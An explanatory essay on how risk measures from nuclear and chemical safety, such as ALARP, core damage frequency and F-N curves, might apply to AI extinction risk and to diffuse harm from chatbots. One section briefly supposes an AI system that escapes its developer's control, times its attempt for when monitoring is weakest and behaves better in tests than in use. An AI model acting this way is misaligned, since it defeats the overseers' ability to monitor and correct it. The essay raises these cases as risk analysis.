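# Common measures of risk in safety-critical fields, and whether they could express harm from AI

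## What a common measure of risk does, and two AI harms to try it on

A common measure of risk is a unit for stating and comparing different dangers, together with rules for adding them up and, often, a limit. Safety-critical fields have built several. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor's fuel will be severely damaged, chemical-plant inspectors plot the frequency of accidents against their death tolls, and health economists count years of life weighted by how healthy those years are. A regulator can use such a unit to compare two very different plants, or to work out whether a safety valve would reduce risk more than a thicker wall at the same cost. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed unit. People who fear a catastrophe from it tend to give a bare probability, and it is even less clear what number would describe a small harm to very many users. Whether the older measures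 could do better depends on how they work, starting with what "risk" means.

### Frequency and consequence

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, described risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) as the chance of something adverse and its consequences, taken together. In everyday speech, people tend to mean only one of the two. A racegoer who says a horse is taking a risk at a high fence often means that a fall would be nasty, whatever the odds. HSE wanted any estimate of risk to include a probability, the event it refers to, and how severe the consequences would be.

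A risk is also different from a hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear approach to workplaces in general, uses "hazard" for the potential to do harm and "risk" for the chance that a hazard will harm someone in a specified way. A store of flammable liquid is a hazard, and a firm can cut the risk by keeping less of the liquid or storing it better. By these definitions, an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who has access to the model and what other obstacles they face.

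The simplest way to join frequency and consequence is to multiply them. Where an accident has several possible death tolls, one multiplies each toll N by its yearly frequency f and adds up the products:

expected fatalities per year = f₁N₁ + f₂N₂ + f₃N₃ + …

Two imaginary plants each have 100,000 neighbours. Plant A leaks a little gas and kills one neighbour every year. Plant B leaks nothing, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 1,000 neighbours. Both plants have one expected fatality a year. Over thirty years, plant A kills thirty people, while plant B has about a 97% chance of killing nobody and about a 3% chance of killing 1,000 or more.

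Individual risk, the chance that a hazard kills one particular or average person in a year, is also the same for both plants, at 1 in 100,000 for a neighbour. The plants differ in societal risk, the chance that a hazard kills many people in one event, whoever they are. The process-safety firm Primatech explains in *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* that when a second operator comes to work beside the first, the individual risk stays the same but the risk to the group rises.

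Both figures have their uses. HSE's individual risks run from 1 in 10 million a year for death by lightning, through 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed workers in industries such as mining, to 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend. Those numbers help a person choose a job or a hobby, but they are less help to a government deciding whether to allow a dam above a town. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people, in what HSE called the worst post-war accident in Western Europe. Whether plant B is worse than plant A, and by how much, is a question of values that the multiplication cannot settle.

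A frequency also needs a denominator, which is easy to overlook. If a type of accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the owner of a single reactor can expect never to see it, but a world with 400 such reactors should expect one every 25 years. Similarly, if flying carries a one in ten million chance of death per flight-hour for each person aboard, a passenger who flies 10 hours a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in a million, while a pilot who flies 800 hours runs a risk of 1 in 12,500, even though the aircraft is equally safe for both. Chemical engineers have counted deaths per 100 million hours of exposure because a plant manager can picture 1,000 people, who together work about that many hours in their lifetimes.

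Some dangers arise only once, so their risk has no repeating denominator, such as a year. A patient undergoes a particular operation once, and quoting the chance of dying from it as a yearly rate would suggest that the patient faces that danger every year. AI is hard to fit to one denominator because it seems to pose both kinds of danger. Harm from a chatbot might sensibly have a rate per user per year, but the danger from building the first system that can escape human control looks more like the danger from an operation.

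### Limits, goals and the duty to keep reducing

When regulators know the size of a risk, they must still decide how safe is safe enough, a question the engineer Chauncey Starr raised in 1969. They have answered it in different ways, and people often confuse these answers.

A limit is a level of risk that no activity may exceed, while a goal is a level to aim for. An operator who misses a goal is expected to explain why but has not broken a rule. The third device is a duty with no fixed level. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

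If a factory worker's yearly chance of death is 1 in 5,000, the owner has met a limit of 1 in 1,000. Under ALARP, the owner must still buy a £20,000 guard that would halve the risk, but may refuse a £50 million rebuild that would reduce it by 1%. HSE says the owner may stop when further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. The word "grossly" favours safety, since an owner can't refuse a measure just because its cost is slightly above its benefit.

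HSE combined the limit and the duty in a scheme of three bands:

- Unacceptable: the activity cannot go ahead whatever its benefits, unless the operator changes it so that the risk falls.
- Tolerable: the activity may go ahead, provided that the risk is ALARP.
- Broadly acceptable: the risk is so small that the operator need do nothing more, apart from watching for changes.

The middle band causes the most misunderstanding. HSE uses "tolerating" a risk to mean living with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible, whereas "accepting" a risk means taking it pretty well as it is. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for the British rules on major chemical accidents, repeats that risks in the middle band are tolerable only when they are ALARP. The consultancy Risktec describes the top band slightly more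 loosely, as intolerable "except in extraordinary circumstances".

Somebody has to choose where to put the two boundaries between the three bands. The risk-management firm DNV, in *Risk criteria* (2017), concluded that the numbers represent an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. HSE took a similar view in 1992, and concluded from it that the final say on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people who have to bear it as well as to experts. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, had found that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety regulation worked. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in 1988. HSE has given few figures since, and in 2001 it offered numerical boundaries only for a few categories of risk, such as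 accidents that kill.

### Four questions for any measure

A unit of risk that works well for boilers may fail for software, and the failure may not be obvious from the resulting number. Four questions help to find it.

1. Is the counted event well defined?
2. Can anyone estimate its frequency?
3. Is there a defensible rule for adding?
4. Who accepted the measure, and for what decision?

A forecast can be misread when the event it predicts isn't clearly defined. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford recalls Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complaining that experts predict things like a "currency crisis" without defining one or setting a date. AI forecasts have the same problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as the news site Axios reported in *AI's extinction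 debate breaks containment*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, cited the same 25% in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) as a chance of human extinction, although things could go really, really badly without humanity dying out.

The frequency of road deaths can be found by counting, since more than 5,000 people a year died on British roads when HSE was writing. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers estimate their frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. The frequency of an event that has never happened, and whose causes nobody can yet list, can only be estimated by judgement. Tetlock's remedy for loose judgement is to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happens. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast that everyone will die. But forecasts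 of smaller losses from AI can be checked, and a good record on those would give some reason to trust forecasts of larger ones.

The rules for adding different harms together are often implicit in a measure's definitions. HSE admitted that its comparisons count all deaths equally, and that this creates a bias against risks such as radiation, which mostly shortens lives instead of ending them suddenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts set one level of harm from AI incidents at 100,000 deaths or an equivalent $220 billion in damage, which is $2.2 million a death. Its expert survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), defines a major harm event as one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a ratio of $2 billion a death. The survey does not present its two thresholds as equivalents, so it does not contradict the forecasts. But anyone who counted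 such events would give equal weight to losses that differ about 900-fold on the scale used in the forecasts.

The question about acceptance matters because a number that suits one decision may mislead in another. HSE stressed in 2001 that it was explaining its own decisions, not telling firms what to do, and that firms copying its approach should bear the different context in mind. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, note that industry uses HSE's document widely, and their title suggests they think industry has used it badly. Harford gives an example from outside safety. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. The forecast may have been right, but the company needed to know whether the computing would happen on mainframes.

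### The two test harms

Most measures of risk were developed for accidents that kill between one person and a few thousand. Two harms from AI, one far above that range and one far below it, are a hard test for these measures. The numbers used for both harms are inputs to the arithmetic, not findings, and any result based on them is no more certain than they are.

The catastrophic harm is human extinction caused by AI. Its high input is a probability of 10% within ten years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote on X that people at the company sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," so the input is below his own figure. He called the risk from existing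 models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026), but worried about later systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. His estimate is one well-informed person's opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports. Axios suggests that people in an AI laboratory can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

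The low input is a 0.8% chance within ten years, interpolated from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and a straight line between those dates gives about 0.8% for the decade to late 2036. The same experts' figure for extinction should be lower, perhaps much lower, because a catastrophe that spared most of humanity would also count. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of about 1,700 people answering jzima's question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) put the chance at only 1% in late 2025, for all causes, although no forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

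Other choices would have been reasonable. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models about a catastrophe of the same size. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, or about 2% using the same straight-line estimate. The human experts' forecasts for 2030 also varied widely with the assumed pace of AI progress, from 0.08% if it is slow to 1% if it is rapid.

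With a world population of about 8 billion, the high input gives 800 million expected fatalities and the low one 64 million. Extinction also removes the distinction between individual and societal risk, since an event that kills everybody has the same probability for each person as for the species. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the high input gives everyone alive a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 100, the same as the solo rock climber's. The low input gives 1 in 1,250, not far below the risk for the most exposed miners. The even spread is a simplification, and Hubinger's remark about existing models suggests that he, at least, would put most of the danger late in the decade.

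The diffuse harm is a hypothetical loss of life satisfaction among people who use chatbots. Survey researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose 100 million users each lose 0.05 points for one year. No study has found such a loss, and its size is invented, small enough that no user would notice it.

| | Extinction | Diffuse loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers it | About 8 billion people | 100 million chatbot users |
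| Loss for each person | Death | 0.05 points of life satisfaction for a year |
| Probability | 10% (high) or 0.8% (low) within ten years | Certain, by assumption |
| Expected fatalities | 800 million or 64 million | None |

The diffuse loss totals 5 million points of life satisfaction for a year. The total would be the same if 5 million users each lost a full point and the other 95 million lost nothing, though many people would consider that outcome worse, or at least different. Both versions amount to zero expected fatalities.

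## Core damage frequency in nuclear regulation

Nuclear engineers usually state the risk of a severe accident as a core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. CDF is a surrogate measure, an easily calculated quantity used in place of the harm that matters, mainly death from radiation.

Damage to the fuel is a good stand-in for harm to the public because the fuel holds nearly all of a reactor's radioactive material. Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but by-products in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output. Pumps must carry that heat away for days, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. Accidents as different as a burst pipe, a fire in a cable room and an operator's mistake endanger the public mainly by leaving the fuel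 without cooling.

### From component failures to a frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the frequency of an accident by breaking it into component failures and combining their probabilities. Engineers start from an initiating event, such as the loss of a power line, and ask in turn whether each safety system works. The branching answers form an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, illustrated the method in a study of five plants with a blackout at the Surry plant in Virginia. A much simpler blackout example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic.

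An imaginary plant loses outside power once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Each of its two diesel generators fails 1 time in 20, so if the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 400. A steam-driven pump can then cool the fuel until its batteries run out, but the pump also fails 1 time in 20. If the pump works, outside power has a 1 in 10 chance of not returning before the batteries run out. If the pump fails, power must return within about an hour, and half the time it does not.

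| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Times per million years | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator starts | 0.04 × 399/400 | 39,900 | Safe |
| No generator, pump works, power returns in time | 0.04 × 1/400 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5 | Safe |
| No generator, pump works, power returns too late | 0.04 × 1/400 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 9.5 | Damaged |
| No generator, pump fails, power returns in time | 0.04 × 1/400 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.5 | Safe |
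| No generator, pump fails, power returns too late | 0.04 × 1/400 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.5 | Damaged |

The two damaging sequences add up to 12 accidents per million years, or about one every 83,000 years. A full PRA repeats this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other starting points, and the sum of all the results is the plant's CDF.

That result is low mostly because it multiplies 1 in 20 by 1 in 20. Suppose a flood or a bad batch of diesel disables both generators at once on 1 occasion in 100. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 80, and the frequency of fuel damage rises fivefold, although each generator is almost as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can include one in the calculation only if they have thought of it.

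*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a proposal from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, separates three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA. Analysts may have the wrong failure rate for a pump, a poor model of how its seals behave without cooling, or an analysis that leaves something out. More data on pumps will help with the first kind but not with omissions.

### The Reactor Safety Study

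American regulators originally did without such numbers. They chose a set of severe but plausible accidents, used pessimistic assumptions, and required several layers of protection against each accident. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history commissioned by the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts on reactor safeguards, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of an ordinary American reactor until the agency published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975.

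Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team built event trees for two plants, one of them Surry, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Most melts would kill few people or none, because the containment, a strong, sealed building around the reactor, would hold back most of the radioactive material or release it slowly.

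The study became famous for its summary, which compared reactor accidents with other hazards, partly in graphs of frequency against death toll. It estimated that with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about 1 in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It put an average person's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident, if they lived near the plants, at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out deaths from cancers that would appear years later, which would be more numerous in many accidents.

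In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group's 1978 report praised the method as an advance and recommended wider use, but said that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also thought the summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse in arguments over nuclear power.

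In response, the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the summary in January 1979 and said that they did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable, but they kept the method. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident therefore improved the reputation of event trees, though not of the meteorite comparison.

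### The goals of 1983 and 1986

Two official inquiries into Three Mile Island told the NRC to say more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. After several years of workshops and drafts, the commissioners issued a set of safety goals in 1983 for a two-year trial. The set included a design objective that large core melts should normally happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a sum of money worth spending to avoid each unit of radiation dose. Staff could not use the set to decide on licences during the trial. They compared some past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, though the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

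The final policy statement, in August 1986, dropped both the core-melt objective and the sum of money. What remained were two general goals, that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to individuals or to society, and two numerical health objectives:

- An average person living within a mile of a plant should run a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
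- People living within 10 miles should run a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The background risks were about 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer, so the objectives are 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Both are individual risks in HSE's sense. The cancer objective was meant to serve the goal about society, but it does not become stricter when more people live near the plant. One of the commissioners, Frederick Bernthal, objected to this in his separate views on the statement, and the staff raised the problem again in 1997.

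To show that a plant meets either objective, an analyst has to trace an accident from the first equipment failure to the resulting deaths among people living nearby. The commissioners wanted something simpler and suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they did not define "large". The staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they ended the search with the commissioners' approval.

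The advisory committee proposed the core-melt frequency target again in 1987, as the lowest layer of a hierarchy with the general goals at the top, and added that no more than one core melt in ten should lead to a large release. In a June 1990 memorandum, the commissioners told their staff that a frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year was "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on preventing accidents, but they forbade using it as a licensing requirement.

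### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

There is a tidy derivation of the benchmark from the cancer objective. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, takes it from the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007). In the risk assessment for Surry, a neighbour's chance of eventually dying of cancer after the worst release was 0.4%. If every core melt were that bad, the highest frequency compatible with the objective would be:

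permitted cancer risk ÷ chance of fatal cancer per accident = 0.000002 ÷ 0.004 = 0.0005 a year

That is 5 in 10,000, which the staff rounded down to 1 in 10,000. They did the same for prompt deaths. The worst early release at Surry gave a neighbour a 3% chance of prompt death, and 5 in 10 million divided by 3% is 1.67 in 100,000. The staff rounded this down to set a second benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for large releases that happen before the neighbours can leave.

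But the core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 cannot have come from the 2007 calculation, because it is much older. White dates the derivation to the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the figure already appears in the advisory committee's first proposal of October 1980, the 1982 draft and the 1983 trial goals. In 1983 the cancer objective also still averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, rather than the later 10.

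The NRC history records that the people who first proposed the target gave other reasons. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents like Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all American reactors. With 200 reactors, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per reactor means an average of one accident every 50 years. The advisory committee was thinking partly about what anyone could prove. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made it hard to show with great confidence that a plant would do much better than 1 in 10,000, so the committee also asked for protection after a core melt. The target was a round number that engineers thought they could reach and the industry found acceptable.

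The later derivation does show that the benchmark is strict enough to satisfy the cancer objective. Even if every melt were as bad as the worst at Surry, the risk would be a fifth of the limit. The margin may be far larger. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, cites a newer analysis in which the most serious release from one plant gives a neighbour a 1.5 in a million chance of early death, instead of 3%. If such releases happened once in 100,000 years, the neighbour's yearly risk of early death would be more than 30,000 times below the objective. EPRI represents an industry that would welcome looser targets, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. A surrogate derived from the worst case at one plant can be a very poor guide to the actual harm at another.

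### The refusal to make it a goal

In 1996 the advisory committee recommended promoting the benchmark to a full safety goal. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, described the staff's view of the arguments. The public might understand a goal about damaged cores more easily than one about fractions of cancer risk. Estimates of core damage are also less uncertain than estimates of deaths, since they do not depend on the highly variable physics of what happens after the fuel melts. And the goal would commit the NRC to preventing such accidents whether or not they killed anyone.

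The health objectives leave out much of the harm a reactor accident can cause. The accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor and frightened people across the region but released little radiation. The 1986 Chernobyl accident made large areas of land unusable, a loss for which the NRC has no numerical goal. The policy statement mentions evacuations and lost public confidence among the reasons to avoid core damage.

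Callan noted that the change would mean some plants that met the health objectives no longer counted as safe enough. He also worried that a goal for core damage alone would encourage operators to neglect containment. For example, a hypothetical plant C damages its core once in 10,000 years, and its containment fails in 1 of every 100 such accidents. Plant D damages its core once in 100,000 years, but its containment fails half the time. Plant D's CDF is ten times lower, yet it releases radioactive material five times as often.

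The staff recommended a general goal of preventing severe core damage, without a number. The commissioners rejected it in June 2000 and told the staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. They agreed that the revised policy could mention CDF as a surrogate. But when Travers sent them the revised text in 2001, they rejected it and asked for a more thorough revision later. The policy statement has not changed since 1986, so CDF, the best-known number in American reactor safety, is not among its objectives.

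In practice this made little difference. The NRC's staff count a safety upgrade as clearly substantial if it cuts a plant's CDF by 1 in 10,000 a year or more. When the owner of a plant above the benchmark wants to change its licence on risk grounds, the staff look for a change that lowers the CDF or leaves it the same. The measure won acceptance because it was useful to the people making these decisions, who could apply it without settling how many deaths a melted core is equivalent to.

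### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three famous accidents damaged reactor cores in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. That is one accident for about every 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor for every 4,000 reactor-years. Both rates are higher than the American benchmark and several times higher than typical estimates.

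Some of the gap could be due to luck, because there have been so few accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, we can calculate how unlikely three would be.

| Assumed true frequency | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 50,000 (nearer to many later American estimates) | 0.4 | 0.8% |

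Three accidents are compatible with the benchmark but hard to reconcile with the lower estimates if those apply to every reactor in the world. Engineers reply that the estimates don't apply that widely. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with an unstable core and no Western-style containment, and no American PRA covered it. Ordinary water-cooled plants in the United States have had one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which would be unremarkable at the benchmark frequency, though a single accident is a poor basis for any rate.

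A second reply is that reactors have improved. Operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and American plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima, so the average over sixty years overstates the danger from a plant today. This is probably right, but the same improvements are evidence that earlier assessments missed things. In its study of five plants, the NRC reported that experience since 1975 had revealed new types of failure, including leaks from pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems, as well as new ways to prevent core damage. At Fukushima, one wave flooded the emergency generators of several reactors. An estimate that treats each reactor separately does not easily account for such common-cause failures.

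The count also depends on which accidents are classed as core damage, and people can disagree about this even though melting fuel is a physical event. A fuel blockage partly melted the core of the small Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and fuel melted at the French Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980. Including such cases makes the record look worse, but it also mixes small early designs with large modern ones.

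Another gap, which the advisory committee pointed out in 1987, was that the methods described a plant's design much better than how people ran it. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

### Other kinds of reactor, and the rules of 2026

The benchmarks have worked less well outside light-water reactors, the kind for which engineers developed them. These reactors use ordinary water to cool solid fuel in metal tubes, and they make up almost all American power reactors. In some molten-salt designs the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so "core melt" does not identify an accident. Some gas-cooled designs seal the fuel into millions of tiny coated particles that might leak gradually without the core ever collapsing. White stresses that the numerical targets depend on how accidents unfold in large light-water plants.

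One way around this is to measure the release of radioactive material. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 plots each family of accidents by its frequency and the radiation dose at the edge of the site, regardless of what happened inside the reactor. The method still needs a detailed risk assessment, and it brings back the uncertainty that CDF avoided.

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules, now known as Part 53, that would suit any type of reactor. The staff's draft would have made the two health objectives a legal requirement for the first time. White objected that this would in effect force every applicant to produce a full PRA. The commissioners rejected the requirement in 2024, and the Part 53 rule of 2026 leaves applicants to propose and justify their own risk measures, which may include CDF where it makes sense. As a result, two plants licensed under the same rule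 may report numbers that nobody can compare.

In 2026, the NRC also proposed dropping the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its radiation rules. For radiation doses, ALARA is the American counterpart of Britain's ALARP. In a May 2025 order, the president had told the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it, that even a very small dose carries a proportionately small risk. The NRC had already removed the phrase from its safety goals between the 1982 draft and the 1983 trial version. Without ALARA, an operator who met the dose limits would have no general duty to reduce doses further, so much more would depend on whether the limits were right.

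### Does AI have a damaged core?

For AI, the closest equivalent to a melted core might be a system running outside its developer's control, for example after copying itself to computers the developer cannot reach. Researchers have suggested counting such events. An event tree could include three steps: an AI system attempts to escape, monitoring misses the attempt, and staff fail to shut the system down in time. If each had a 1 in 100 chance in a given year, multiplying them would give 1 in a million.

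That multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, as the first calculation for the diesel generators did. Unlike a battery, a capable AI system that was working towards escape might well choose to act when the monitoring was weakest. It might also behave better in tests than in use, in which case failure rates from tests would be too low. The NRC had the same difficulty with human saboteurs. It left sabotage out of its safety goals in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and the 2001 draft still left it out. Deliberate action is a large part of what people fear from AI, so a measure that excluded it would be of little use.

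Many of the other routes to catastrophe do not involve loss of control. When someone gets help from an AI model to make a pathogen, the model remains on its developer's servers and does what its user asks, so nothing equivalent to core damage has occurred. Treating the trained model as the fuel, since it holds the dangerous capability in one place, and counting thefts of it would miss harm done through ordinary access. As with plants C and D, a developer could score well on either count while the danger grew elsewhere.

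A more modest measure might still work for one type of AI system and one type of harm. The commissioners allowed something similar in 1990, when they said that different classes of reactor could have different subsidiary targets under the same health objectives. The health objectives do not mention cores, so one could apply them to AI. The high input for extinction, spread evenly over the decade, gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 100, which is 20,000 times the NRC's objective for prompt death. The low input gives a yearly risk of 1 in 1,250, which is 1,600 times the objective. Even if the low input were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still slightly exceed what the NRC considers an insignificant addition to the risk of someone living near a plant.

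Working back from the objective to a target for developers is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that one loss of control in ten led to extinction. The worldwide chance of losing control could then be at most 5 in a million a year. A reactor's target doesn't need to be divided among plants, because few people live within a mile of more than one. But extinction caused by any developer would kill everyone, so 20 developers would have to share the allowance, at 1 in 4 million a year each. The 1 in 10 is the weak point in this calculation. For Surry, physicists could model how a plume spreads and what a dose does to the body, but nobody has a comparable model of what an escaped AI system would do.

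Experience could not check such a target soon, either. After several years without an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly frequency is below about 3 divided by the number of years. If twenty developers went three years without losing control, they would have 60 developer-years of experience, enough to rule out frequencies above about 5% a year. Nobody could test reactor estimates of 1 in 10,000 a year until reactors had operated for decades and had several disasters.

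Core damage frequency would not capture the diffuse loss of life satisfaction. This loss happens while the chatbots are working normally, so an event tree for it would have no failure probabilities to multiply, and the resulting frequency would be zero. The nuclear equivalent is the small amount of radioactive material that plants release in routine operation. The NRC judged the risks from these releases too small to analyse plant by plant against its safety goals, and has controlled them with dose limits and the ALARA duty, which it now proposes to drop.

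## F-N curves for accidents that kill many people

A melted core adds the same amount to core damage frequency whether it kills nobody or thousands. Chemical plants have no single event like a melted core, and the same leak might kill one worker, or several hundred people if the wind carries it into a town. Inspectors therefore look at the whole range of possible death tolls using an F-N curve, a graph with logarithmic axes that shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

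### From a list of accidents to a curve

An imaginary plant stores chlorine and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) near a town. Its analysts have reduced everything that might go wrong to five accidents. The frequencies and expected deaths in the table are per million years.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident (f) | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Expected deaths (f × N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
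| Flash fire at a pump | 1 | 2,000 | 2,625 | 2,000 |
| Burning jet from a pipe | 4 | 500 | 625 | 2,000 |
| Explosion of a gas tank | 20 | 100 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Chlorine leak, wind blowing away from the town | 60 | 20 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Chlorine leak, wind blowing towards the town | 300 | 5 | 5 | 1,500 |

Each value of F is the sum of the f values from the bottom of the table up to that row. Only the worst leak kills 300 people, so F at 300 is 5. Both leaks kill at least 60, so F at 60 is 5 + 20 = 25. Adding the tank explosion brings F to 125, and continuing up the table brings it to 2,625 for accidents that kill at least one person. A plot of F against N descends in steps from left to right. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with equal intervals representing tenfold changes, so the rarest accidents remain visible beside the most common.

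The last column adds up to 8,700 deaths per million years, or about one every 115 years. The curve yields the same total if one adds up its height at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 300. The tank explosion contributes to the height at every N from 1 to 20, so the sum includes it twenty times, once for each death:

2,625 + (3 × 625) + (16 × 125) + (40 × 25) + (240 × 5) = 8,700

Nobody can judge this sum by eye on logarithmic axes, which matters for an objection to the way regulators use the curves.

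The Dutch risk analyst Ben Ale explains in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) why plotting each accident as a separate point worked badly. A tank can leak in endlessly many ways, from a pinhole to a complete rupture, so analysts have to pick a few to represent the rest. The plotted points depend heavily on how they divide up the possibilities. If they replaced the tank explosion with two versions, killing 18 and 22 people, each would be half as frequent and the plant's points would look different, though the cumulative curve would hardly change.

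### From Farmer's line to official criteria

In 1967 Reginald Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed judging reactors by a line on a graph. One axis showed the frequency of an accident and the other showed the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. A design was acceptable if its accidents fell below the line, which required larger releases to be rarer. He wanted to replace the usual division between "credible" accidents, which designers had to guard against, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. The Reactor Safety Study later included similar graphs with deaths in place of iodine.

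The method reached the chemical industry through a study of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside a cluster of refineries and stores of fuel and chemicals. HSE published an assessment of the combined risk to these residents in 1978 and a second report in 1981. *Risk is of all Time* (Ale, 2005) recounts that the authority for Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam, followed the Canvey example and commissioned calculations for six industrial activities. The potential for disaster looked high even compared with flood risk in the Netherlands. According to Ale, the results for societal risk stayed secret for about five years because industry disliked them.

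Dutch officials had other reasons to want numerical limits on risk. In 1975, a proposal to bring tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam led to talk of explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*. The country was also too small to keep every house far from every hazardous plant. The province of Groningen, where a chemical industry was growing around the port of Eemshaven, proposed its own criteria in the late 1970s, and national limits followed in the 1980s.

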